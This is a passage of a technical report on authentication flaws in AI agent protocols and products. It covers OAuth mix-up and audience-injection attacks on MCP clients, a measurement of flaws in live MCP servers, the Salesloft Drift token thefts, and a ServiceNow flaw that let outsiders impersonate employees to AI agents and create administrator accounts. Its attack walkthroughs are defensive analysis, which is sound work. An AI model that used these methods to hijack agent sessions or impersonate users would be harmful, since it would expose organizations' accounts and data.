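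The protocol's TypeScript SDK had related problems. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) covers five advisories published for it on 20 October. In one, CVE-2026-111769, a client that followed a redirect to another domain could send its client secret and refresh token there. With the update, clients follow redirects only within the same origin. In another, CVE-2026-111771, servers accepted tokens issued for a different service, which is the audience failure described in the previous section. As with the Python flaw, installing the update does not fix this by itself, because a developer must also turn on the new audience check.

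### The mix-up attack and its repair

The closest precedent for the Python flaw is an attack described in *On the security of modern Single Sign-On Protocols* (Mainka, Mladenov and Schwenk, 2015). It exploited OpenID Connect's optional features for finding a new login service and registering with it automatically. A malicious discovery service could combine an honest service's login page with an attacker's token endpoint. The user logged in as normal, and the website then sent the authorization code and its own client credentials to the attacker. The attack worked on two of the four libraries officially certified at the time. Mainka and colleagues blamed the specification, so they expected any library that supported both features to be vulnerable.

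A year later, in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) found four attacks on OAuth while trying to prove it secure. One was the mix-up attack, in which a client that works with several login services confuses an honest one with the attacker's. The user logs in at the honest service, but the client tries to redeem the resulting authorization code at the attacker's service.

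The main version of the attack required the attacker to alter both the user's first request to the client and the client's reply. The client also had to offer the attacker's login service as an option, record which service the user chose, and use the same return address for every service. A second version did not require control of the network. The user picked the attacker's service, which then forwarded the browser to the honest one. A vigilant user might have noticed the switch.

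Fett and colleagues traced the problem to the message that returns the code, which did not reliably identify the login service that sent it. They proposed that each login service add its name to that message and that the client compare it with the name it expected. They proved in a formal model of the web that this stops the mix-up attack, and found that it also stops the 2015 attack. The OAuth working group's draft standard, which named the new field "iss" for issuer, became RFC 9207. MCP has now adopted it through a proposal under which a client must abandon the login if the name it receives does not match exactly.

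This response check works only alongside the older metadata check on the issuer named in the login details. If those details carry the real service's name but an attacker's token endpoint, the response check passes, because the real service replies with its real name. The Model Context Protocol draft specification says that the response check "provides no protection if the expected issuer was obtained from an unvalidated source". If an attacker's login service instead uses its own name throughout the details, they pass the metadata check. The response check can then detect the mismatch only if the honest service includes its name when it returns the code. A machine-to-machine login has no such response, so protection depends on the developer having named the right service in advance.

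The difference between the checks may explain an apparent conflict between the list of affected releases and a compatibility guide from the company Zuplo, dated 31 July. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* reports that this version "still performs no issuer validation". Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* reports that the newer version does perform it, yet 2.0.0 is also on the list. The guide probably records the response check, and 2.0.0 probably performed that check without adequately validating the metadata behind it.

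### When the credential names its audience

Pedram Hosseyni, Ralf Küsters and Tim Würtele found a way around the protection a client gets from signing a fresh statement for each login that names the intended recipient. That protection might make such a client seem safer than one with a shared secret. Their paper, which the University of Stuttgart announced in *Audience Injection*, appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

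Many OAuth standards let a client use the login service's token endpoint address as the audience of its statement. The client learns that address from the login service, so a malicious service can publish an honest service's address as its own. The client may then sign a statement whose audience is the honest service and give it to the malicious one. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) lists further conditions for the attack, which also requires the client to use the same key pair with both services and to authenticate to the malicious service at an address other than the token endpoint.

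The honest service finds a valid signature and its own address as the audience, so it accepts the attacker as the client. Sender-constrained tokens cannot prevent this, because the attacker requests the token in the client's name and can tie it to its own key. The preferred fix is for the client to validate the login service's issuer name and use it as the only audience. Using a separate key pair for each login service also works.

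The Python SDK's documentation already requires the issuer name as the audience. But a client that takes this name from unchecked metadata can still address its statement to the wrong service, so this fix also depends on the metadata check.

### Why an old lesson became urgent

By 2016 it was clear that a client needs to know which login service each credential belongs to, and to check that it is talking to that service before sending anything. Few developers acted on this. Luo, Wang and colleagues explain that people considered mix-up attacks a low practical risk because one of the client's login services had to be malicious or compromised. This was hard to arrange on a website that offered only Google and Facebook logins. The risk grew with integration platforms, which connect one user account to many outside services.

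MCP clients face the same risk, and the attack is easier to carry out. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) notes that OAuth developed around many clients using one login service, whereas in MCP one client talks to many servers. An attacker can publish an MCP server and wait for a client to connect and ask where to log in, without having to compromise a well-known login service or sit on the user's network.

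The flaw was public for months before it was fixed. Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* described it in early 2026 and listed the missing checks. Anthropic's disclosure programme had confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate, because a public request to make issuer validation mandatory already covered the problem. Belt also proposed requiring all of a login service's addresses to share one host name. This would stop some credentials from being sent to the wrong service, but it would also reject legitimate services that use several host names, as Google does.

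The draft by Würtele and colleagues extends the mix-up problem to services, including agentic AI services, that let the public contribute tools. The client must track the exact tool for which each login began, even when two tools use the same login service. The draft's main fix is to give each tool its own return address and check that the response arrives at the address belonging to that login. MCP's designers considered a separate return address for each issuer but chose the issuer check instead. The draft accepts existing mix-up defences as a substitute only under certain conditions, one of which is that the client identifies a login service by its issuer name and does not let a tool's contributor enter the login and token addresses individually.

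## A measurement of authentication in 7,973 live MCP servers

The Python SDK flaw was in the client. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often MCP servers and the login services behind them make the checks they are responsible for. The team, mostly from Fudan University in Shanghai, recorded how thousands of servers authenticate their callers, then tested a much smaller group of OAuth logins in detail.

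### Finding the servers

The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for signs of MCP. After removing repeats of the same address and port, they had 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a well-formed MCP reply. Two researchers then checked a random sample of 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

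Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and the remaining 2,312 (29.00%) relied on a static token or API key.

The first figure probably overstates the risk, because most servers in a random sample of the open ones were tests or demonstrations that did not seem to hold sensitive data. One exception was a customer database meant for a company's internal use. Without stealing or replaying a credential, any caller could access more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

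The percentages are also based on network addresses, not operators. The team later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely and found that 387 (35%) were duplicates, such as several copies of one service. If duplicates are equally common among the rest, the 7,973 servers represent about 5,200 separate services.

### From 2,428 OAuth servers to 119

To test a login, the researchers needed a client ID from each login service. Getting one by hand from every operator would have taken too long, so they kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which issues an ID automatically. They then removed:

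- 387 duplicates
- 32 servers that turned out to need no login
- 573 servers that they could not test, of which 316 were behind company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 had no working registration after all
- 7 servers that completed the login without involving the user

This left 119 servers, and every one had at least one confirmed flaw. They made up 4.9% of the OAuth servers and 1.5% of all the servers found, and the selection was far from random. The team chose only servers that offered dynamic registration, which is where the most common flaw occurred. The 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise registration may not have this flaw. The team also could not test servers behind access controls, and the companies that run those may be more careful than average.

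Without the registration flaws, at least 102 of the 119 servers (85.7%) would still have a flaw. But the study does not show that every MCP server with OAuth is flawed.

The selection also weakens one of the paper's explanations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers often default to dynamic registration, and point out that all 1,118 servers advertised it. But only servers that advertised it were included in the 1,118. The share of OAuth servers that advertised it, 46%, is a more useful figure.

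### Nine bindings that can fail

A secure login has to keep several things linked, such as a client and its return address, or a login request and the code it produces. Each of the study's nine flaw types breaks such a link.

| Category | Flaw | Binding that fails | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Open registration | A client ID and a return address that really belongs to that client | 114 (95.8%) |
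| Client registration | Unverified client ID | The ID in a login request and an actual registration | 12 (10.1%) |
| Delegated login | No PKCE upstream | The MCP server's login request to a third party and the code exchange that follows | 12 (10.1%) |
| Delegated login | Unprotected routing data | A third-party login and the MCP client it was for | 7 (5.9%) |
| Open client environment | Weakened PKCE | A login request and the exchange of its code | 81 (68.1%) |
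| Open client environment | Incomplete consent page | The user's approval and the address that will receive the code | 72 (60.5%) |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Loose return address | A login request and the registered return address | 28 (23.5%) |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Weak state value | A login response and the browser session that started the login | 3 (2.5%) |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Reusable code | An authorization code and a single exchange | 6 (5.0%) |

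With open registration, an anonymous caller can register any return address, so an attacker can obtain a genuine client ID whose authorization codes go to the attacker. The study recommends that login services accept only approved patterns of return address or switch to Client ID Metadata Documents. The first remedy is hard to apply because a service meant for unknown clients has no easy way to determine which addresses to approve. The 95.8% is therefore close to the share of open registration endpoints that are really open. Metadata documents also allow unknown clients, but they tie each one to a web domain.

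Of the 119 servers, 81 used delegated login, meaning they also logged the user in at a third-party service. Twelve of these required PKCE from the MCP client but did not use it in their own login to the third party. Forty servers put routing data, such as the client's return address, in a value that passed through the user's browser, and seven trusted that value without checking whether it had been changed. Servers can fix this by storing the data themselves and sending only a random reference to it through the browser.

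In an "open client environment", such as the user's laptop, the client cannot keep a secret, so PKCE is the main protection for the authorization code. The 81 servers with weakened PKCE accepted logins with no code challenge, or with an older method that uses the unhashed verifier as the challenge, which exposes the verifier to anyone who sees the login request. A login service can fix this by refusing both kinds of request. The MCP client cannot fix it alone, because a service's metadata may list PKCE support without indicating whether the service requires it.

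The 72 incomplete consent pages did not show where the code would go, so a user could not spot a local program posing as a familiar application.

None of the nine tests checks whether an MCP server accepts a token issued for another server. The study examined how clients obtain tokens, so it gives no estimate of how common audience confusion is.

### Replayed codes and stolen codes

Reusable codes were the only flaw in the table that allows replay in the strict sense, and they were rare. The other 113 servers had no confirmed flaw of this kind. Flaws that let someone obtain or redeem another person's code were far more common.

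Single use offers little protection against those. Suppose an attacker has registered a client at an open endpoint and a user approves its login. The code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it once. No honest client will try to exchange the same code, so there is no second request to reveal the theft. PKCE does not help, since the attacker's own client started the login. If the attacker instead intercepts a code from an honest client's login, PKCE should make the code useless. However, 81 servers allowed logins without PKCE or with a weakened form of it.

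These rates measure missing checks, not successful thefts. An attacker who relies on open registration still has to get a user to open a login link and approve the request. Incomplete consent pages are therefore more serious, because the return address is one of the few clues that could warn the user.

### Nine CVEs and three case studies

The team reported the confirmed flaws that had practical impact and received nine CVE numbers. One was for the exposed customer database (CVE-2025-61510), and seven were for open registration. One of those seven, CVE-2026-26390, affected a server that lets coding tools read an application's error reports. The server accepted any return address at registration, so an attacker could take over the MCP session of a user who approved the wrong login.

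The ninth, CVE-2025-69898, affected a document workspace whose login service accepted return addresses that the client had not registered and did not require PKCE. An attacker who stole an authorization code could therefore exchange it for an access token and take control of the account. Requiring an exact match with a registered address would have kept the code from the attacker, and requiring PKCE would have limited what a stolen code could be used for.

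The remaining case study involved a database management server that put the client's return address in the data it sent through the third-party login, then trusted the address that came back. An attacker who changed the address could receive the user's authorization and take over the account.

Public vulnerability records may reflect such problems poorly. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset of disclosed flaws, found them concentrated in input validation failures, where software acts on text it should have checked first.

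### How reliable the counts are

The detector monitored the traffic of an ordinary MCP client, VS Code Copilot, and matched each login request to its response and code exchange. It distinguished the user's login to the MCP server from any further login to a third party. Some flaws were visible in this traffic. To find others, the detector sent altered requests and checked whether the server rejected them, and researchers inspected the consent pages by hand.

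The detector raised 379 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 325 by hand and rejected 54, a precision of 85.75%. Precision varied widely between types of flaw. For unverified client IDs, the detector produced 18 false alarms and 12 confirmed cases, because it stopped following redirects after five steps and missed later checks. The rarer flaws therefore needed manual review.

The researchers know of one flaw that the detector missed, which gives a recall of 99.69%. That is probably an upper limit, since they did not count every case in which a server passed a test. The counts for the nine flaws add up to 335, not 325, but this small inconsistency does not change the overall pattern.

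For ethical reasons, the team did not complete attacks on real users. It used only publicly reachable servers and its own accounts, and replayed codes only from its own sessions. If completing an attack would have meant taking over someone else's account, the researchers stopped after confirming that the check was missing and tested the full consequence only in a controlled environment.

### Ordinary OAuth services in 2022

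Login services outside MCP often have security gaps too. In *OAuch*, Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen (2022) built a tool with 113 tests and ran it on 100 public OAuth services, 75 of them from the world's 10,000 most popular websites. Of the 100 services, 97 lacked any countermeasure against at least one known threat.

| Finding | 100 OAuth services, 2022 | 119 MCP servers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
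| Accepts a used authorization code | 14% | 5.0% |
| Does not match return addresses exactly | 47% | 23.5% |
| Does not insist on PKCE with a hashed challenge | 100% | 68.1% |
| Offers dynamic client registration | 0% | 100%, by selection |

The samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but the MCP servers do better on each of the older checks. Their most common flaw comes from a feature that none of the 2022 services offered, since those services required a developer to register each client in advance.

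Philippaerts and colleagues also report that an attacker could switch PKCE off at 9 of the 21 services that supported it, or 43%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 68.1% for MCP, because the MCP test also counts servers that merely make PKCE optional, as every service did in 2022. The weakness still matters more for MCP, because 97% of the older services gave clients a secret that offered some protection for a stolen code, while a program on a laptop cannot keep such a secret confidential.

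The 2022 results on refresh tokens were worse. Only about half of the services used rotation, and 44% of those still accepted the old token. None of the services that refused a used refresh token revoked the live one, so rotation did not provide its intended theft detection at any service. The MCP study did not test refresh tokens, so it does not show whether this has improved.

Some operators told Philippaerts and colleagues that they ignored the newer security guidance because it was only a draft. That reason no longer applies, since Lodderstedt and colleagues published the final version in 2025.

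### Later counts

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) audited 414 MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. Padilla excluded servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which left out many of the better-protected ones, so the result does not show that OAuth use fell sharply after May. A server without OAuth may still require a key. The one scan that counted servers with no credential check at all found 106 among 464 (23%).

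A much smaller sample gives an even lower figure. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) reached 76 servers listed in two public registries. Of these, 63 required authentication, 7 were open, and 6 failed to connect properly. The hosting platform seemed to matter most. On Smithery, which puts a login in front of the servers it hosts, 53 of 56 required authentication, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. Sohail published in September 2026 but dates the measurements to June 2025, so they may be older than the May study.

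The share of open servers ranges from 9% to 41%, and much of the difference probably comes from where each researcher looked. Search engines pick up anything left running, whereas registries list servers that their owners meant to publish. The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's largest scan, 193 were gone three days later. The 7,973 servers were also only part of the population. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses on 28 April.

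Nobody appears to have repeated the nine tests since the protocol deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026. That change addresses the most common flaw, but only at login services that close their old registration endpoints.

### One authorization, many callers

Even after a flawless login, later calls may be insecure, because many MCP servers store a credential for the service behind them and use it for every call. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied servers that do this without checking who is calling, a problem they named caller identity confusion.

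Suppose an MCP server logs in to Slack once, when it starts, with a company's token. An employee's agent uses the server to post a message. Five minutes later, a different program that can reach the server requests the contents of a private channel. If the server checks only that it is logged in to Slack, it fetches the messages. Slack receives the same valid token both times, so it cannot tell that the requests came from different programs. The server is a confused deputy, because the second program can use its access to Slack without ever having the token.

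Huang and colleagues analysed the source code of 6,137 open-source server projects. Their tool followed each route from an incoming call to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for a check on the current caller. If the code left this unclear, the tool ran the server and observed whether the call succeeded. It classified 2,846 projects (46.4%) as insecure.

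That total covers more than reused authorization. In the paper's breakdown by type of project, 1,279 entries had no check at all, and 1,639 checked while running, but incompletely or against a result held in memory. In the smallest group, with 242 entries, the server checked once and stored the result. This is the clearest form of reused authorization, because the stored approval serves every later caller. A project can appear in more than one group.

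An attacker must also be able to reach the server to exploit an insecure project. Many MCP servers run only on a user's own computer, where other local programs are the main concern. The researchers separately examined 87 popular projects and found 8 with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to how developers implement authorization, not to the MCP specification. A server can fix it by tying each stored authorization to the caller it was for and checking on every call that the caller matches. An MCP server with OAuth already has the information to do this, because it can identify the user from the access token in each call. A server that accepts one shared API key from everyone cannot tell its callers apart until it gives them separate credentials.

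## Salesloft Drift and ServiceNow: reused credentials in deployed products

Researchers found the MCP flaws described so far in tests. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens against real companies, probably hundreds of them. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft that answers visitors on companies' websites. Drift connects to those companies' other systems, including Salesforce, where many keep customer records and support tickets. Each connection needs a credential, and Drift stored those credentials for all its customers.

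### From a code repository to customers' records

Google's threat researchers gave the first detailed account of the thefts from Salesforce in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On its *Trust Center* notice page, Salesloft, now Clari/Salesloft, reported what investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, found inside Drift.

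The intrusion began in Salesloft's GitHub account, which the attacker had access to between March and June 2025. The attacker downloaded code from several repositories and searched for secrets, then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens. Clari/Salesloft gives no date for that last step. After the company's September update, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

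| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion begins |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker exports data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The attacker reads some Google Workspace email with other Drift tokens |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google reports the email thefts, and Salesforce disables the Drift connection |
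| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns |
| 30 September | Mandiant finishes its investigation |

The usual victim count is 700. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) omits "potentially" and says that attackers compromised the applications of more than 700. The omission matters because an organization could be exposed without losing data. In Okta's own case, the attacker had a token for its Salesforce account but got no data. Two other victims, Cloudflare (2025) and Palo Alto Networks in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025), put the number in the hundreds, which is the safer figure.

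### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, published a timeline of the attacker's steps that is precise almost to the second. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August, using the stolen Drift credential. Over the next few days, the attacker studied how the account was organized and how much data it held, and took some case data. The main theft came on 17 August. The attacker logged in from a new network address at 11:11, exported the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

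The stolen data included customers' contact details and the text of their support tickets, but no attachments. At other companies the attacker also took records of accounts, users and sales opportunities. The data stolen from Palo Alto Networks was mostly business contacts, internal sales records and basic case data.

### Why Salesforce accepted the requests

Salesforce had issued the tokens to Drift, an application that each customer had approved. A token presented by the attacker was genuine, current, and intended for Salesforce, and it carried Drift's permissions. It would have passed every check described in the earlier sections, including the audience check. The attacker also didn't need a password or second factor, because the customer's administrator had already logged in when connecting Drift.

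The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) explains that when another group tricked employees into approving malicious applications, the activity could look like that of a trusted integration because Salesforce had issued the tokens. The same applies to Drift, where the application really was the trusted one. Larsen and colleagues write that the problem did not come from a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, which is fair, but the platform did accept plain bearer tokens.

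Okta calls the attack a replay of stolen tokens, but only the holder had changed, which makes it credential reuse.

The attacker's requests did come from different network addresses than Drift's. Clari/Salesloft told the makers of connected products that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a published list of addresses, and to treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect. Some of the attacker's connections came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A service could have detected the mismatch on the first request, but only if someone had configured it to compare addresses.

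### Credentials inside the stolen data

Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. After each export, the attacker searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store large databases. Support tickets can contain such credentials because people paste logs and settings into them when something stops working.

Cloudflare does not ask customers to send secrets in tickets, but it found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. One stolen Drift credential had therefore exposed tokens that gave access to the accounts of Cloudflare's customers, who may never have heard of Drift. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and saw no suspicious use.

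Some evidence suggests that the attacker tried to use such credentials. On 9 August, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, someone at the same network address tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from, but suggests another Drift customer as one possible source. Neither Google's advisory nor Cloudflare's account names a company that the attacker entered with a credential found this way, so the extent of the secondary harm is unknown.

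### What revocation ended

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token that connected Drift to Salesforce. According to the FBI, this ended any access the attackers had to victims' Salesforce accounts through Drift.

But the revocation came 12 days after the first known misuse and two days after the last, so the attacker may already have finished. It blocked further access but could not protect the data already copied or the credentials in it.

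Each of those credentials had to be revoked separately by whoever had issued it, and the people who could do this found out late. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the main export. Cloudflare replaced the 104 API tokens between 26 and 29 August, so the attacker had held working copies of at least some of them for nine days or more. Cloudflare notified its affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export. If a customer had pasted a password for some other system into a ticket, Cloudflare could not change it.

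Salesloft also misjudged the scope at first, saying in its early notices that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google's researchers reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the integration. Drift customers were then advised to treat every credential stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

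Salesloft also made the repairs in a risky order. When it first revoked the Salesforce connections, it asked administrators to log in and reconnect before Mandiant had started work. Clari/Salesloft gives the start of that work as 26 August in one notice and 28 August in another. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. If the attacker could still read Drift's token store in late August, every customer who reconnected would have exposed a new token. No source reports that this happened, but a company in this position should secure its token store before asking customers to reconnect.

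OAuth made one part of the clean-up easier, because Salesloft invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once by replacing the client keys it managed centrally. Customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke the key themselves in that service.

Revoking access also disrupted legitimate work. Salesforce disabled the Drift connection on 28 August and all of Salesloft's other integrations later that day, according to Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*. Sales teams could no longer import records from Salesforce or log their activity there, although Mandiant found nothing beyond limited reconnaissance in the main Salesloft application. Operators who revoke access on suspicion can expect complaints about such disruption, so some will wait for proof.

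### The stolen token that failed

Okta, which sells login and identity software, was also a Drift customer. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that somebody tried to use a stolen Drift token to access Okta's Salesforce account. The attempt failed because it came from an unapproved network address, and Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved ones. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, described a "short burst of attempts" to CyberScoop.

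The failed attempt on Okta is close to a controlled test, because the attacker and the application were the same as in the successful thefts and the deciding difference was a setting. This account comes from Okta, which uses it to promote security standards and products, but the setting that blocked the attack is a Salesforce feature.

Few companies had done the same. Bradbury says this is because somebody has to set up address restrictions by hand, with help from every supplier, and Okta adds that many online services don't offer them. Neither obstacle made them impossible here, since Salesforce supported them and Drift had published its addresses before the attack.

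An address list would not stop an attacker who sends requests from the supplier's own servers. The Drift attacker had been inside Drift's cloud environment, so Okta's defence worked partly because the attacker chose to connect from elsewhere.

### ServiceNow: a secret that every customer shared

In the second case, the credential did not prove the user's identity even before anyone misused it. ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use for IT support and other internal services. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, lets employees file a ticket or order equipment from a chat program such as Slack. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells security for business software, found a flaw (CVE-2025-12420) that let an outsider who knew an employee's email address impersonate that employee to the chatbot and the AI agents behind it.

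Suppose an employee types "order me a laptop" into a chat program, which forwards the message to ServiceNow. ServiceNow has to work out which program is calling and which employee wrote the message. The program can identify itself with a fixed secret, much like a password. ServiceNow identifies the employee by matching the person in the chat program to a ServiceNow account, which is called account linking.

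ServiceNow later added connections for AI agents, so that agents from other companies could hand tasks to its own through A2A. These connections used the same two steps, and neither step proved anything:

- The secret was identical in every customer's installation and did not change. If 1,000 companies run the software, a leak at any one of them exposes the other 999.
- Account linking required only a matching email address, with no second factor. Colleagues, customers and strangers often know an employee's email address.

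Companies that required single sign-on and a second factor were still exposed, because these requests did not go through the ordinary login.

AppOmni considers the two faults fairly minor by themselves. At worst, an outsider could have sent a message to the support desk in an employee's name, without being able to read the answer. The AI agents made the faults critical because they could carry out instructions with the impersonated employee's permissions. ServiceNow shipped an example agent that could create records in any database table, and in AppOmni's test an outsider could use it to get a new administrator account.

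Two other controls might have limited the damage. Customers generally believed that an agent could run outside testing only after someone deployed it to a chat channel, but in fact any active agent could run. The example agent asked for confirmation before changing anything, but ServiceNow accepted the answer from the same caller it had failed to identify, so an impostor could approve their own request.

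### The repair, and whether anyone was attacked

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared credentials and removing the example agent. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* quotes ServiceNow as saying that on 30 October it updated most of the installations it hosts. Customers who run the software themselves have to install the update. The fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. AppOmni and the official record differ on whether the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents is 5.0.24 or 5.0.26, so anyone on a version between the two should assume it is affected.

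MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026, 74 days after the fix, and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. Red Hot Cyber quotes ServiceNow as saying it was not aware of any exploitation against its customers. On 14 January, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none".

That is reassuring but not conclusive, because ServiceNow handled everything in such a conversation under the impersonated employee's identity, and a careful attacker might have left little that looked wrong. An unexplained new administrator account would be easier to notice.

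AppOmni describes the repairs as "point-in-time fixes". It does not say whether each customer now has a different secret, and a new shared secret would fail in the same way once it leaked. Customers can also repeat the mistake in their own connections and agents. AppOmni recommends a second factor for account linking, a review before a new agent goes live, and regular removal of unused agents. It warns that changing the second-factor setting does nothing unless the script that links the accounts also carries out the extra check, so an administrator could believe the protection is on when it isn't.

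### Which defences would have helped

The same defence can work in one case and be useless in the other, because Drift's tokens were sound credentials that attackers had obtained, while ServiceNow's secret could not identify a caller, no matter who held it.

| Defence | Drift | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter lifetime | Little help alone | Little help while customers share the secret |
| Key-bound tokens | Yes, if the thief could not also copy the key | Partly, if each caller has its own key |
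| Network restrictions | Yes, as at Okta | Probably, where callers have known addresses |
| Separate secret for each customer | No, the tokens were already separate | Yes, against a leak from another customer |
| Second factor | No, not when a program presents a token | Yes, during account linking |

Shortening credential lifetimes is the most popular of the five recommendations here, and the weakest. Larsen and colleagues recommend session timeouts in Salesforce, which limit how long a stolen session works. But the main export at Cloudflare would have finished before even a five-minute token expired, and the thief also held refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens.

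Regularly replacing the underlying secrets helps more. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets of its connected services every week. The attacker used Cloudflare's Drift credential over about four and a half days, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling between the first login and the main export. It would have helped only if the attacker could not get the new secret from the same place as the old one.

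A key-bound, or sender-constrained, token addresses the Drift theft more directly. Okta, which sells software that supports this method, recommends it. An attacker who copied Drift's token database could not have used the tokens if the key was in separate hardware, but could have if the key was in the same database. At ServiceNow, a separate key for each calling program would have identified the program but not the employee who wrote the message. A key copied into every installation would have been no better than the shared secret.

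For the same reason, giving each company its own secret would have fixed only half of the ServiceNow flaw. Anyone who obtained one company's secret could still have impersonated all of that company's employees. AppOmni argues that requiring a second factor would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. Of the five defences, it is the only one that checks the employee. A second factor is awkward for an agent that works overnight, since nobody is there to enter a code, but a company could have the employee link the account in advance.

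None of the five limits what a valid credential can do. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, which does not seem to require permission to export every support ticket. If Drift's access had excluded tickets, the thief would not have obtained the 104 API tokens. Likewise, ServiceNow's example agent did not need write access to every table.

### The same theft in 2026

Starting in late October 2025, attackers repeated the Drift pattern by stealing tokens from Gainsight, another supplier of business software. Okta says that more than 200 organizations had tokens exposed, and that the same controls protected Okta again.

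The clearest case in 2026 is the breach of Klue, which sells information about business competitors. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, an attacker used a stolen GitHub access token on 11 June to insert code into the service that connects Klue to its customers' systems. The code collected the customers' OAuth access and refresh tokens. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* relays an account from Huntress, a security company and one of the victims. Huntress traces the break-in to a credential that was created for an abandoned prototype and left active. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, a US financial regulator, lists Slack, Google Drive and Zoom among the connected services and describes an extortion campaign against the affected organizations.

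The response was much faster than in the Drift case. Salesforce alerted Klue on 12 June, and Klue replaced its OAuth credentials that morning, one day after the attacker began collecting them. Huntress and others still lost data. Klue writes that the suspicious activity originated from its integration service. If that means the requests came from Klue's own servers, a list of approved addresses would have let them through. Klue has since banned personal access tokens on GitHub and moved to credentials that expire quickly.

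In March 2026 an attacker also used a token stolen from the AI company Context.ai to enter the Google Workspace account of an employee at Vercel, a web hosting company. From there, the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and began listing customers' stored settings, which can include secrets. According to Trend Micro, the companies have confirmed these steps, but a later offer to sell Vercel's data is unverified.

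The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an October breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of users.

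## The Agent2Agent protocol: what is checked and what is left to implementers

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents that may belong to different companies and cannot see each other's memory or tools. Google introduced it in April 2025, and specification.website dates version 1.0 to March 2026. A2A requires an agent to authenticate every request but lets its operator choose how. ServiceNow used A2A to let other companies' agents hand tasks to its own, and it had itself designed the checks that failed.

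### From the Agent Card to a finished booking

In the Lisbon example, the travel agent is the client and the hotel's agent is the server. Under the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a booking runs as follows:

1. The travel agent fetches the hotel's Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, addresses and accepted kinds of credential. The card can come from a standard address on the hotel's domain, a registry or the travel agent's own settings.
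2. If the card has a signature, the travel agent should verify it.
3. The travel agent obtains a credential, such as an access token from the hotel's login service. A2A does not cover this step.
4. The travel agent sends a message with the booking request. The credential and the protocol version go in HTTP headers. The message itself has an ID that the travel agent creates.
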